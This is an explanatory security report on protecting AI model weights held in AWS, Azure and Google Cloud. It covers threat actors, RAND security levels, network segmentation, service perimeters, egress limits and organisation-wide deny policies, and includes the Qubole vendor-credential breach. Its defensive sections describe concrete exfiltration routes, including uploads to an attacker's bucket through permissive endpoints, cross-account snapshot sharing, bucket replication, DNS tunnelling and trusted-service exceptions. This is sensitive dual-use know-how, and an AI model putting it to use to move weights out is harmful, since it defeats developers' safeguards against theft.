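# Isolating AI model weights inside a hyperscale cloud: network boundaries, keys and trust in the provider

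## Model weights in a rented cloud and who can reach them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A language model is, in practice, a fairly short program that combines its input with billions or trillions of these numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Many AI developers keep their weights on other companies' machines. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud are the main "hyperscale" clouds, which rent out computing from very large data centres to many customers at once. Isolating weights in such a cloud means limiting which people and programs can reach the part of the developer's rented environment that holds them (the weight segment) to a small number, and then working out what access the provider could still gain.

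A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 2 TB if each is stored in two bytes. A checkpoint, or saved copy, of that model fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. Checkpoints from the middle of a training run are often several times larger because they also hold numbers the training program needs to resume, but a thief who only wants to run the model can leave those behind.

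*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), explains why the weights file is worth stealing. Reproducing the weights legitimately requires data, methods and computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run it, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*.

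The owner cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, because a plain weights file runs without any permission check. Even if the developer cancels the stolen login and deletes the original, a copy in another country still works. By RAND's count, at least one leak, and arguably two, had already involved models that were among the most capable of their time. A Meta language model leaked online in 2023, and in early 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak there.

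Developers still rent, mostly because they need so much computing capacity. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) lists agreements that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had announced by mid-2026: up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another 5 from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and more from SpaceX. Claude runs on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Using three clouds protects the developer against an outage or a price rise at any one of them. However, a model served from all three stores its weights in each of them, so the weights are only as secure as the least secure cloud.

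Smaller hosting firms add to the exposure. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies, told customers in November 2026 about a security breach. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, name Cursor, Notion and Uber among the companies affected by a Fireworks breach.

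### From a request to a running model

Suppose an engineer needs a machine to run the 2 TB model. The engineer sends a request to the control plane, the provider's software and interfaces for creating, configuring, copying and deleting resources. The request specifies a machine type, a starting disk image, a network to join and an identity for the machine. The control plane checks the engineer's credentials against the permissions in the developer's tenancy, meaning the developer's own accounts and resources on a cloud shared with other customers. It then picks a physical server with spare capacity, called the host.

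The host runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer among several users. The hypervisor sets aside processor cores, memory and accelerators (the graphics processors and similar chips that do a model's arithmetic) and starts a virtual machine, which looks like a complete computer from the inside. The largest virtual machines with accelerators usually fill a whole host. The smaller machines that support them by converting checkpoints or preparing data often share a host with other virtual machines.

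The checkpoint is loaded through the data plane, the part of a cloud service that stores, moves and processes the customer's data. A program in the virtual machine gets a short-lived credential for the machine's identity and sends a read request to object storage, a service that stores files of almost any size and delivers them over the network. The storage service checks the permission, gets the decryption key from a key service and streams the file. At 100 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes 160 seconds. The bytes arrive in the host's memory and move to the accelerators in pieces. An accelerator with 192 GB of memory holds less than a tenth of this model, so the engineer needs at least eleven, and therefore a second machine if each machine has eight.

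By now the weights are in object storage (usually as several replicas), in the memory of two hosts and in the memory of eleven or more accelerators. If the loading program keeps a local cache, they are on a disk as well. The control plane can take a snapshot of a disk, a copy of its contents at one moment, on a single command without anyone logging in to the machine. A login without permission to read the checkpoint in object storage may therefore still have permission to snapshot the disk and share the snapshot with an outside account. RAND's analysis treats stray copies like these as a separate route to theft, however well the developer guards the main copy. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, outside the cloud.

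The trusted base is every person, program and device whose failure or misconduct could expose the weights. Here it includes the engineer, the engineer's laptop, the developer's login system, the control plane, the storage and key services, the hypervisor, and the firmware on the host, its network card and its accelerators. It also includes the provider's staff who can change any of those, and everyone with a key to the building. No customer can fully list the provider's half of the trusted base, but it is still the right standard for judging a protection, which should either remove something from the trusted base or force an attacker to defeat two parts of it where one would have been enough.

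### Six adversaries

This section separates attackers by where they start, because a defence against one may do nothing against another. Most of the real cases here come from RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to get at weights.

1. A thief with a stolen employee login. The thief tricks an engineer or breaks into a home computer, and then has whatever rights the engineer has. The breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. A dishonest employee holds the same rights without having to steal them, so much the same defences apply.

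2. Another customer who exploits a managed service, meaning software such as a database that the provider operates for many customers at once. This attacker needs an ordinary cloud account and a flaw, and nothing at all from the developer. ChaosDB (2021) and CosmosEscape (2026) were flaws that opened one customer's data to another.

3. Another customer on the same host, who either breaks out of a virtual machine through the hypervisor or stays inside it and infers secrets from the hardware that both customers use. Researchers have shown information leaking between programs that share graphics processors.

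4. A single provider operator: one member of the provider's staff who misuses legitimate tools, for money, under threat or because of a false story. The recruiter can pose as anybody, so the operator may never learn who the client is. An outsider who steals one of the provider's own secrets ends up in a similar position. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, hackers with a stolen cryptographic key forged login tokens and got into accounts at dozens of organisations.

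5. The provider acting as a company, by its own choice or under a legal order. Internal approvals and logs, which might stop or expose a lone operator, are little help here, because the company controls them. RAND warns that governments may compel suppliers by law or reach secret agreements with them. It adds that its analysis understates the difficulty for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations at home.

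6. Someone with physical access to the servers, who could be a technician, a burglar or a soldier. Thieves at a Chicago data centre incapacitated the guard and carried off equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. More delicate methods exist. Researchers have recovered encryption keys from memory chips by freezing them with liquid nitrogen and restarting the computer with special software.

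A capable state can be several of these at once, by phishing the developer, recruiting an employee of the provider and serving the provider with a legal order.

### RAND's security levels

The usual yardstick for how much protection is enough also comes from the 2024 RAND work. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand, and attached a list of measures to each. The requirements are cumulative. For a developer on rented machines they come to roughly this:

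| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it means for a rented cloud |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud data centres are good enough; the developer encrypts the weights and logs access to them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Standard data centres still pass; keys sit in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A cloud network only for sensitive data (RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS); no machines shared with other organisations |
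| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing (hardware that protects the weights while a program uses them) |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use in special tamper-proof hardware |

SL3 is probably the highest level that a standard cloud service can meet. RAND suspected that none could meet SL4, though "a more boutique service" might, and it judged that no one could meet SL5 in 2024. Even SL3 is a slightly awkward fit for a public cloud. It bars all third-party services from accessing the weights, but that rule can hardly apply to the cloud that stores them, because SL3 also makes provision for cloud storage.

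These are expert judgements, and the experts agreed far more about the bottom of the table than the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the lists as benchmarks, not as a complete standard.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up from July 2026, keeps the five levels for weights but renames them WSL1 to WSL5. It also adds a parallel scale for research ideas, which are harder to lock up because people also carry them in their heads. The top level alone now has a draft successor, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from March 2026. Its threat model is an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The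 draft calls for a network with no external connections, containing "weight enclaves" that are each within a single building and have a physical cap on how fast data can leave. That rules out the ordinary control plane of a public cloud, which customers reach over the internet. A provider could perhaps build and run such a site for one developer, but it would have little in common with what Azure, AWS and Google Cloud normally rent out.

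Actual practice was well short of this in the last public estimate. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower. That was a personal guess, and it is now a year and a half old. In RAND's table, SL3 is also about the highest level a developer can reach on a standard cloud.

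### What a segment adds

Engineers on a research network need connections to download software packages, share notebooks, send results to dashboards and move files between projects. Any of these connections can also carry weights out. A thief with a stolen login can take the checkpoint if the account has read access to it and there is one route to the internet. Copying the 2 TB file out at 10 gigabits per second takes 27 minutes.

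The thief may not need all the data, either. Models still work decently with each weight cut to four bits, which reduces the example to 500 GB, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. In the example, that means 200 GB, which takes less than three minutes to send, too fast for a security team that relies on an alarm and a human response.

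A weight segment keeps the checkpoints, and the few machines that load them, behind a boundary with few exits. The rest of the research network stays connected and receives the model's answers without receiving its weights. This is workable because the answers are much smaller than the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests, among other limits, that researchers who run their own code on the weights take out less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year in total, which here is 20 GB. RAND estimates that a person reads about 100 bits per second, so 20 GB is enough text for fifty people to read day and night for a year.

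RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, and some believed the limits would severely harm legitimate work without stopping theft. The limits do hamper this work, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internals requires full access to the weights. People who use it must either work inside the boundary or change their tools.

Isolating the weights in their own cloud segment protects mainly against a thief with a stolen login. A segment that uses few managed services and no shared hosts also gives other customers less to attack. Isolation protects much less against the provider, because the provider's own software enforces the network rules and permissions that form the boundary.

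## Building the network boundary around the weights

A developer can build the boundary in six steps, which are much the same on all three clouds. The checkpoints should go in last, because several of the settings are open by default.

1. Create a separate account (AWS), subscription (Azure) or project (Google Cloud) that holds weights and nothing else. Many access rules apply to a whole account, and a rule such as "only storage in this account" achieves little if the account also holds everybody's notebooks.

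2. Create a virtual network, a private range of addresses for the segment's machines, with no route to the internet. On AWS the developer simply never adds an internet gateway. New networks on Azure and Google Cloud come with a default internet route, which the developer has to remove or override. Machines get private addresses only. The network should also stay unconnected to the research network: as Microsoft explains, machines in a directly linked ("peered") network can use a private endpoint too, so a link would give every research machine a path to the weight storage.

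3. Add private endpoints for storage, keys and logging. A private endpoint is an address inside the virtual network through which machines reach a cloud service without the public internet. On Azure, a storage account needs one endpoint for object storage and another for shared files. The log store belongs inside the boundary as well, since a program that can write log entries can write weights into them.

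4. Switch off public access to the same services. A private endpoint adds a door and leaves the old one open. Azure storage accounts accept connections from any network by default, and a key vault has its own setting for private endpoints only. S3, the object storage on AWS, keeps its public address for all customers, so the developer writes a rule on each bucket (a named container for files) that refuses requests from anywhere except the segment's endpoint.

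5. Set up private name resolution, so that a service's ordinary name leads to the private address. Mistakes here are easy to miss. According to Google Cloud's *About accessing global Google APIs through endpoints*, a name missing from the private records goes on to Google's public name servers, which have an answer for every name under googleapis.com. The program gets a public address and no error. If someone has left an internet route in place, the traffic then bypasses the endpoint and everything appears to work.

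6. Control how people and jobs get in. People can enter through one monitored machine, and jobs through a queue that starts only approved programs. AWS customers can also require services to be created only inside expected networks, which stops someone from launching a job with the segment's permissions outside its walls. Emergency access needs planning too. In a Google Cloud perimeter, browser-based login to virtual machines does not work, and the interactive serial console, a last resort for a broken machine, needs a connection over the internet, as Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* warns.

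### What happens to a packet

Suppose a program in the segment needs to read the 2 TB checkpoint from S3. It looks up S3's public name on the network's name server. AWS keeps a hidden set of private records for the network, so the lookup returns a private address, such as 10.0.1.25. That address belongs to the endpoint's network interface, a virtual network card that AWS has placed in the segment.

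The program opens a connection. Its first packet carries the virtual machine's own address as the source and 10.0.1.25 as the destination. Both are local addresses, so the packet needs no internet route. AWS's network takes it from the endpoint interface to the storage service through a load balancer. An older AWS paper describes this load balancer as working at "layer 4", meaning that it handles addresses and port numbers and ignores the contents. The program and S3 agree on encryption for the connection before the program sends its request, which includes the bucket's name, the file's name and a signature made with the program's credentials. S3 checks the request and returns the file over the same connection.

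Only the program's side can open the connection, which helps against an intruder coming in through the service. But once the connection is open, data can flow both ways, which is enough to allow a 2 TB upload.

The endpoint therefore determines the route that traffic takes but doesn't restrict whose bucket it reaches. The bucket's name and the credentials travel in the encrypted part of the packets, which routing never examines. An upload to a stranger's bucket can have the same source and destination addresses as an upload to the developer's.

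The segment can do its work with no internet gateway, which removes the easiest way for a thief to get the weights out. This matters more than keeping traffic off the internet, because traffic from a virtual machine to AWS's or Google's public service addresses stays on the provider's own network anyway.

### Writing to the thief's own bucket

The policy on a new AWS endpoint allows all users to take all actions on all resources. AWS guidance updated in September 2025 describes how data can leave through an endpoint with this policy. An employee, or an outsider with a stolen company login, can create a bucket in a personal AWS account and give the company login permission to write to it. One upload command on a machine in the segment then sends the checkpoint through the private endpoint to S3, which accepts it because the login is valid and the bucket's owner has allowed the write. The weights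 reach the thief's account without crossing the internet, and the thief can later download them from outside the company's network.

The thief could also bring the personal account's credentials into the segment and use them to upload the weights. The developer's limits on its employees' logins do not apply to those credentials.

An endpoint policy can stop both. AWS's sample policy lets a request through only if the login and the target both belong to the developer's organisation (its group of AWS accounts). The policy only limits what can pass through the endpoint, so a login still needs its usual rights to read or write anything.

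However, an endpoint policy only applies to requests that use the endpoint. A thief who uses the stolen login on a laptop at home reaches S3 through its public address and can have S3 copy the checkpoint directly from the developer's bucket to another one. The data stays inside S3 and never enters the segment's network. To block this, AWS offers two kinds of organisation-wide rule. A service control policy limits what the developer's own logins can do, wherever they are used, and can deny them access to any resource outside the organisation. A resource control policy limits what anyone can do to the developer's resources, and can refuse requests from outside logins or unexpected networks. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* combines these rules with endpoint policies into a "data perimeter", in which only trusted identities can reach trusted resources from expected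 networks.

AWS's sample policies are too permissive for a weight segment because they treat every account in the organisation as trusted. A thief could copy the checkpoint to an ordinary research bucket and take it out through the research network's internet connection. The developer can fix this by naming the weight account in the policy condition instead of the organisation.

Azure is more restrictive by default. Each private endpoint leads to one resource, such as a single storage account, and Azure blocks access to the rest of the service through it, so the thief can't use the developer's endpoint to reach their own storage account. But a thief with permission to create endpoints in the segment could add one that leads to that account. Azure requires the target's owner to approve the connection, which the thief can do as the owner of the account. People who work in the segment should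 therefore not be able to create endpoints.

Google Cloud's endpoints are the broadest. Each gives access to a bundle of services, and the developer chooses between two bundles. The "all-apis" bundle covers most Google programming interfaces, including Maps and Ads, while "vpc-sc" covers only those that Google's perimeter product supports. Both include Cloud Storage without limiting whose buckets a machine can reach, so even with the smaller bundle, the developer needs a perimeter to set that limit.

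### Service perimeters

A service perimeter is a rule enforced by the provider that stops data in its services from being read or copied outside a named set of accounts or networks. The most direct version is Google's VPC Service Controls. The developer lists the projects and services to protect, and Google Cloud refuses requests that cross the perimeter unless a rule allows them. Without such a rule, a copy between two buckets fails if one is inside the perimeter and the other is outside. Google applies the perimeter separately from ordinary permissions, so it still blocks requests from unauthorised networks even if someone has made a bucket public by mistake or stolen the password of a user who can read it.

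The perimeter has no effect on services that other companies run on the internet. A machine with an internet route could still send weights to a rented server elsewhere, so a network without an internet route has to come first.

Azure's equivalent, Network Security Perimeter, is generally available in all public Azure regions. It groups resources such as storage accounts, key vaults and log stores. In its enforced mode, Microsoft blocks all public traffic to and from the group unless a rule allows it, but lets members communicate with each other. Traffic through private endpoints is exempt. The perimeter therefore controls public traffic to and from each service, while what a machine in the segment can do depends on the choice of endpoints and on ordinary permissions.

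| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private path | PrivateLink | Private Link | Private Service Connect |
| What one new endpoint reaches | One service, including other customers' resources | One resource | A bundle of services, including other customers' resources |
| What limits the data's destination | Endpoint policies and organisation-wide policies | The endpoint's fixed target; Network Security Perimeter for public traffic | VPC Service Controls |
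| Setting to check first | The endpoint policy allows everything by default | The perimeter starts in transition mode | A perimeter in dry-run mode only records violations |

Trial modes are useful because a perimeter can break forgotten backups, dashboards and training jobs, and a few weeks of records show which rules the developer needs. But a perimeter in a trial mode can look finished when it is not. In Azure's transition mode, a storage account falls back on its old firewall settings whenever the perimeter has no rule for a connection. If those settings still accept every network, the perimeter does not block any connections.

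### Exceptions and uncovered services

Azure's storage firewall has an exception for "trusted services", meaning Microsoft services that operate from networks the customer cannot include in the firewall's rules. Microsoft names twelve that can get in for particular operations if they are registered under the same company directory as the storage account. One is Azure Import/Export, which moves data in and out of storage on physical drives. A longer list of about fifty services can get in if the customer has given the particular instance permission. It includes Data Factory, a tool for copying data from one store to another. A thief who can create a Data Factory and grant it read access can use it to get past the firewall, and the activity looks like routine data processing.

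Microsoft recommends rules that name individual instances instead of the trusted-services exception. A perimeter in enforced mode ignores the exception altogether, which is the better choice for weights. However, Azure Backup does not support storage accounts in a perimeter. For weights that may be partly a benefit, since a backup is one more copy to protect. The loss of monitoring is a more serious drawback. If a developer puts a perimeter around a log store that feeds Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product, Azure automatically disables Sentinel's detection rules there.

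Central logging is also awkward. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that a resource can join only one perimeter, while large companies usually send logs to a store run by a separate security team. An outbound rule cannot solve this, because it accepts only domain names and Microsoft publishes none for these logs. Links between perimeters, which were in preview when the post was written, are meant to help.

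A strict policy on AWS also needs exceptions. The machine-learning service SageMaker AI fetches ready-made models from buckets that AWS owns, so the policy breaks it until the developer exempts those buckets by name. Exempting a partner's bucket by name is riskier, because if the partner deletes it, a stranger can create a new bucket with the same name and inherit the exemption. AWS therefore advises checking the bucket owner's account number as well as the bucket's name.

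Google's list of limitations includes several that matter for AI work:

- On NetApp Volumes, a shared file service, the perimeter covers the management interface but not the reading and writing of files over the usual file-sharing protocols. A checkpoint stored there depends on the network rules alone.
- The perimeter does not stop an administrator from peering the segment's network with another one.
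- Connecting a perimeter to Google's Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole physical servers, gives no guarantees about data there.
- Some metadata, such as the names of buckets, can cross without a check. A bucket's name has at most 63 characters, so moving even 200 GB this way would take about five billion names. An encryption key would fit in one.

The perimeter confines disk snapshots and machine images, which helps against copies made by management commands. But each of these controls is no stronger than the provider software that enforces it. *CosmosEscape*, an account of the 2026 flaw by the security company Wiz, describes how the attack also reached network-isolated databases, because the gateway it compromised enforced their isolation.

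### Copying time and egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the segment, or how much. The time needed to copy a file, in seconds, is its size in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. A 2 TB checkpoint is 16 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and about 44 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

| Outbound rate | Full checkpoint (2 TB) | Four bits per weight (500 GB) | RAND's tenfold margin (200 GB) |
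|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| 5 kbit/s (about 20 GB a year) | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

A limit on outbound bandwidth gives defenders time to notice a theft and cut the connection. Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, among more than 100 security measures for its weights. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of making it find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

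Slowing a copy down helps only if someone stops it before it finishes. A 44-hour copy that starts on Friday evening finishes on Sunday afternoon, so someone must be able to respond over the weekend. The limit also has to apply to all the exits combined, since ten exits at 100 Mbit/s each add up to 1 Gbit/s. Operators need a running total of outbound data to catch a thief who stays below the alarm threshold for months.

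Data can also leak slowly through name resolution. If the segment's name server forwards unknown names to the internet, a program can hide data in lookups for names under a domain the thief controls. At 1,000 lookups a second with 150 bytes in each, 200 GB would leak in about 15 days. A name server that answers only for an approved list of names prevents this.

A token of English text is about four bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out roughly 32 Mbit/s, easily under a 100 Mbit/s cap. At that rate, a thief who could disguise weights as answers would need less than six days to copy out the full 2 TB, and about 14 hours for 200 GB. For a busy model, the rate limit therefore needs to be combined with checks on what the traffic contains, or with a narrow program at the boundary that passes on only text.

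Where the developer places the bandwidth limit matters as much as its size. Google sets no cap on the total bandwidth to a private endpoint. A copy from one bucket to another happens inside the provider's storage service, where the developer's network limit does not apply, and only a perimeter or an equivalent policy stops it. On Azure, the standard network flow logs do not cover traffic arriving at a private endpoint, so the developer has to measure it using records from the sending machines and the storage service.

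Training makes the boundary harder to build. The machines in a training cluster constantly exchange intermediate results, often at hundreds of gigabits per second each, and they save checkpoints as they go. If a full training checkpoint is 10 TB and the job saves one every hour, the traffic to storage averages 22 Gbit/s. No useful traffic limit can sit between the machines and their storage, so both have to be inside the network segment, with the limit at its outer edge.

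That works as long as the whole run stays at one site. A developer that trains across two data centres, or copies a finished model to a second cloud to serve customers there, deliberately sends weights across the network boundary, and the transfer looks like a theft in the traffic figures. Under a 100 Mbit/s cap, each copy of the finished model would take nearly two days, so engineers will press for an exception. A safer exception is a separate encrypted link to one fixed destination that opens for a single transfer after two people have approved it. Anthropic already requires two people to authorise access to its weights.

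## Limiting who can change or copy the segment through the management interface

The network boundary consists of settings in the developer's tenancy, which anyone with the right permissions can change through the control plane. On AWS, one command deletes the bucket rule that refuses requests from outside the segment's endpoint. Anyone whose account has read permission can then download the checkpoint to a laptop at home. Other commands attach an internet gateway, open a firewall or approve an outsider's private endpoint. None of this requires logging in to a machine in the segment. The trusted base therefore includes the developer's administrators and every program with administrator rights.

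### Copies that never cross the virtual network

An administrator can also have the provider copy the weights within its own storage systems, where the segment's egress limit doesn't apply, without changing the segment's boundary.

If a loading machine keeps the checkpoint on its disk, someone can snapshot the disk and share the snapshot with another AWS account by entering that account's 12-digit number. AWS has a setting that blocks public sharing of snapshots, but it doesn't block sharing with a named account. Encryption helps a little. AWS refuses to share a snapshot encrypted with its default key, and if the snapshot uses a customer-managed key, one whose use the customer controls, the recipient needs access to that key too. But a thief with enough rights can copy the snapshot under a new key and share both. AWS publishes an automated procedure that changes the key's policy and shares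 the snapshot in one run. An incident list on Ecosyste.ms records that Russian military intelligence copied snapshots to its own AWS accounts when it hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016.

S3 can also replicate a bucket by automatically copying each new file to a second bucket, possibly in someone else's account. A thief who sets this up during a training run receives every later checkpoint, and the traffic looks like a backup. Traxler (2022), in *Abusing the Replicator*, showed that replication can leave a gap in the victim's records because AWS does not log the writing of the copy in the source account. The command that sets up the replication is easier to catch. A detection rule from the security software company Elastic, *AWS S3 Bucket Replicated to Another Account*, raises an alert when the destination belongs to a different account.

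Machine images, the templates for starting virtual machines, contain a copy of a disk. Some teams put the weights in the image so that new machines start faster, but then anyone who can share or export the image can also share or export the weights. On Azure, an administrator can generate a download link for a disk, and anyone with the link can download the disk's contents until the link expires, unless the disk's network settings forbid it.

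An administrator can also give outsiders access through a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on ("assume") for a limited time. The role's trust policy lists who may assume it, and the list can include other companies' accounts. Many companies create such roles for vendors that process their data or look for security problems.

### Deny rules above the account

To restrain an account's administrators, the developer needs rules that they cannot change. On AWS, the management account at the top of the organisation sets service control policies and resource control policies for all the other accounts. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these limits apply even to an account's root user, the login that comes with every account and has full access by default. If a policy denies snapshot sharing, an administrator with every other permission in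 the weight account still cannot share a snapshot.

For a weight account, the policy should deny at least these actions to everyone except the program that deploys approved changes:

- sharing or exporting snapshots and machine images
- setting up replication
- changing the policies on buckets, keys and endpoints
- creating roles or changing who may assume them
- adding internet gateways, network links or endpoints
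- switching off logs

Service control policies don't apply to outside accounts. Wiz's *How to use AWS Resource Control Policies* describes how an attacker can exploit this when a company has forbidden its own logins from deleting files in a bucket. An attacker with administrator rights changes the bucket's policy to give an outside account full access, then deletes the files from that account. An attacker can read a checkpoint the same way. A resource control policy blocks this because it applies to outside accounts too.

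Resource control policies cover only some services. The list in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* includes S3, the key service and the service that issues temporary credentials, but not disks or their snapshots. The list is growing quickly, and Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* counted 44 entries in August 2026. If snapshots are still missing, the developer can use a service control policy to deny snapshot sharing and a resource control policy to keep outside accounts from using its encryption keys.

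Neither type of policy restricts the management account. Its administrators can switch off service control policies for the whole organisation, and AWS then detaches them all. Switching the feature back on doesn't reattach them. The management account should therefore hold no weights and have very few users. The policies also stop applying to an account that moves to another organisation. For one new type of account, AWS adds a rule called "BlockOrgEscape", which forbids closing the account, among other actions.

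Azure groups subscriptions into management groups. A policy on a group applies to every subscription in it, and a subscription's owner cannot remove that policy. Azure Policy mostly checks how people configure resources. It can refuse a disk that permits download links, for instance, or a storage account that accepts public traffic. It does much less to control who reads the data, so ordinary permissions matter more than on AWS. The common Contributor role, for example, gives no direct permission to read stored files, but its holder can fetch the storage account's access keys, which give access to all the files in the account. A policy can require storage accounts to disable those keys. A Global Administrator of the company directory can take control of every subscription.

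Google Cloud's organisation policies are ready-made restrictions for a whole organisation or a folder of projects. One allows only people from named company directories to receive permissions. Another limits which projects can use the organisation's disks, images and snapshots. A project owner cannot lift either without a separate role that can be granted only at the organisation level.

### Temporary rights and emergency accounts

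Engineers still need administrator rights at times to repair the segment. With short-lived elevated access, they normally have none, but can request them for a stated reason and lose them after an hour or two. Microsoft and Google sell tools for this, and on AWS the credentials for a role expire after at most 12 hours. A thief who steals an engineer's login while the engineer has no elevated access gets very little. However, a thief who has compromised the engineer's laptop can wait until a request is approved, and an hour of administrator rights is then more than enough, because sharing a snapshot takes seconds.

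Two-person approval partly addresses that problem by requiring a second engineer to agree before the rights become active. This stops a lone insider who has no convincing reason for requesting them. It works better if the second engineer approves the exact change, because someone who approves an hour of general access can't know what the first engineer will do with it.

Both controls depend on the company's login system, which can fail, and a badly written deny rule can lock everybody out. Developers therefore keep one or two emergency accounts that work without the usual login system. These accounts bypass the approval step, so they need other protection: a hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open, an alarm that goes off at every login, and regular testing. The organisation's deny rules still apply to an emergency login in the weight account but not to one in the management account,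 so the developer should guard the management account login most closely.

### The deployment pipeline and the logs

Most changes to the segment should go through a deployment pipeline, a program that reads configuration files from a code repository and applies them to the cloud. The pipeline then holds the rights that the developer has taken away from its own administrators. Anyone who can alter the pipeline's files, its build machine or the software it downloads can use those rights.

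The link between the repository and the cloud is another weak point. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* reports that researchers found AWS roles that were meant for particular GitHub repositories but that anyone could assume, because their creators had left out the condition that names the repository. That exact mistake is no longer possible, but Wiz notes that a condition can still contain a wildcard that matches every repository on GitHub.

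A pipeline for the weight segment needs the same protection as the segment. It should have its own repository, two reviewers for every change and build machines that do no other work. The pipeline can manage the checkpoint bucket without permission to read its files.

Logs should go to a separate account run by different people, so that an intruder who takes over the weight account cannot erase them. The log account still has to be inside the network boundary. Developers on AWS also need to turn on file-level logging for the checkpoint bucket, because AWS's CloudTrail service by default records management commands but not the reading of individual files.

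### The Qubole case

In October 2026 an intruder used one vendor's credentials to take data from many of its customers. Qubole is a data-processing platform that works inside its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer had created a role that Qubole's account could assume if it supplied an "External ID", a code agreed in advance. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, traced the attack for Wiz:

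- On 14 October the intruder, working through a commercial VPN, used credentials from Qubole's AWS account to assume customers' roles.
- From 15 October most of the activity came from a rented server at the hosting company OVH.
- On 18 October the intruder began using a second Qubole login. The same day, a second VPN address assumed roles at several customers in quick succession.
- The activity ended on 26 October.

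At each customer, the intruder listed the buckets the role could reach, looked through their contents and downloaded files, sometimes whole buckets. The intruder also collected passwords and keys for other systems and tested whether they worked. Sentra, the data-security company that first noticed the attack, reports in *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026) that the intruder took about a second to assume each role and read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes. Sentra says more than a dozen organisations were hacked, but its post also mentions "dozens" of affected customers.

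Many of the victims had stopped using Qubole but left the role in place. In most of the environments that Morrow and colleagues examined, the only requests from Qubole's account in October came from the intruder. Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) adds that an earlier campaign, from 8 to 11 October, used the customers' own AWS keys. Investigators have not established a link between the two campaigns.

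The External ID did not stop the intruder, who supplied the right code every time. Two-person approval for administrators would not have helped either, because Qubole could use the roles at any time.

Former customers could have stopped the attack with a resource control policy on who may assume roles. Wiz gives an example that refuses every account outside the organisation except for a list of approved vendors. With Qubole off the list, the first request on 14 October would have failed even though the old roles still existed. Someone would have had to remove Qubole from the list, and these companies had already forgotten to delete the roles, but one central list is much easier to review than hundreds of roles in dozens of accounts. Datadog points out that the policy must also cover all three ways of assuming a role. Otherwise, an outsider can come in through a federated login, which relies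 on another company's login system.

Customers who still used Qubole would have had it on their list of approved vendors, so they needed a rule that limits reads to expected networks. That rule would have refused downloads to a VPN or an OVH server. An account that stores model weights can have both protections, and its list of approved vendors should be empty.

### Tracing everyone who can read a checkpoint

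A developer can test these controls by listing every identity that can read the checkpoint bucket, and then every identity that could grant itself read access. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate real ways of gaining access.

Suppose the developer checks the bucket's permissions and finds an unexpected role alongside those for the training job and the machines that load the model. It was created when someone set up a SageMaker notebook to evaluate the model and accepted the defaults. Aqua Security found that SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write files in every bucket. If six researchers use the notebook, all six can read the checkpoint directly.

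The developer then looks for people who have no read permission but could get it in one or two steps:

| Who | How they could read the checkpoint | People |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrators | Change the bucket's policy | 4 |
| Permission administrators | Give any identity read access, or let a new one assume the loading role | 3 |
| Engineers who can start machines | Start a machine with the loading role and read the file from it | 12 |
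| On-call staff | Run a command on a machine that already has the loading role | 8 |
| Reviewers for the deployment pipeline | Approve a change that does any of the above | 15 |
| Management account administrators | Lift the deny rules, or enter the weight account as its administrator | 2 |
| Login system administrators | Reset a colleague's login and use it | 5 |

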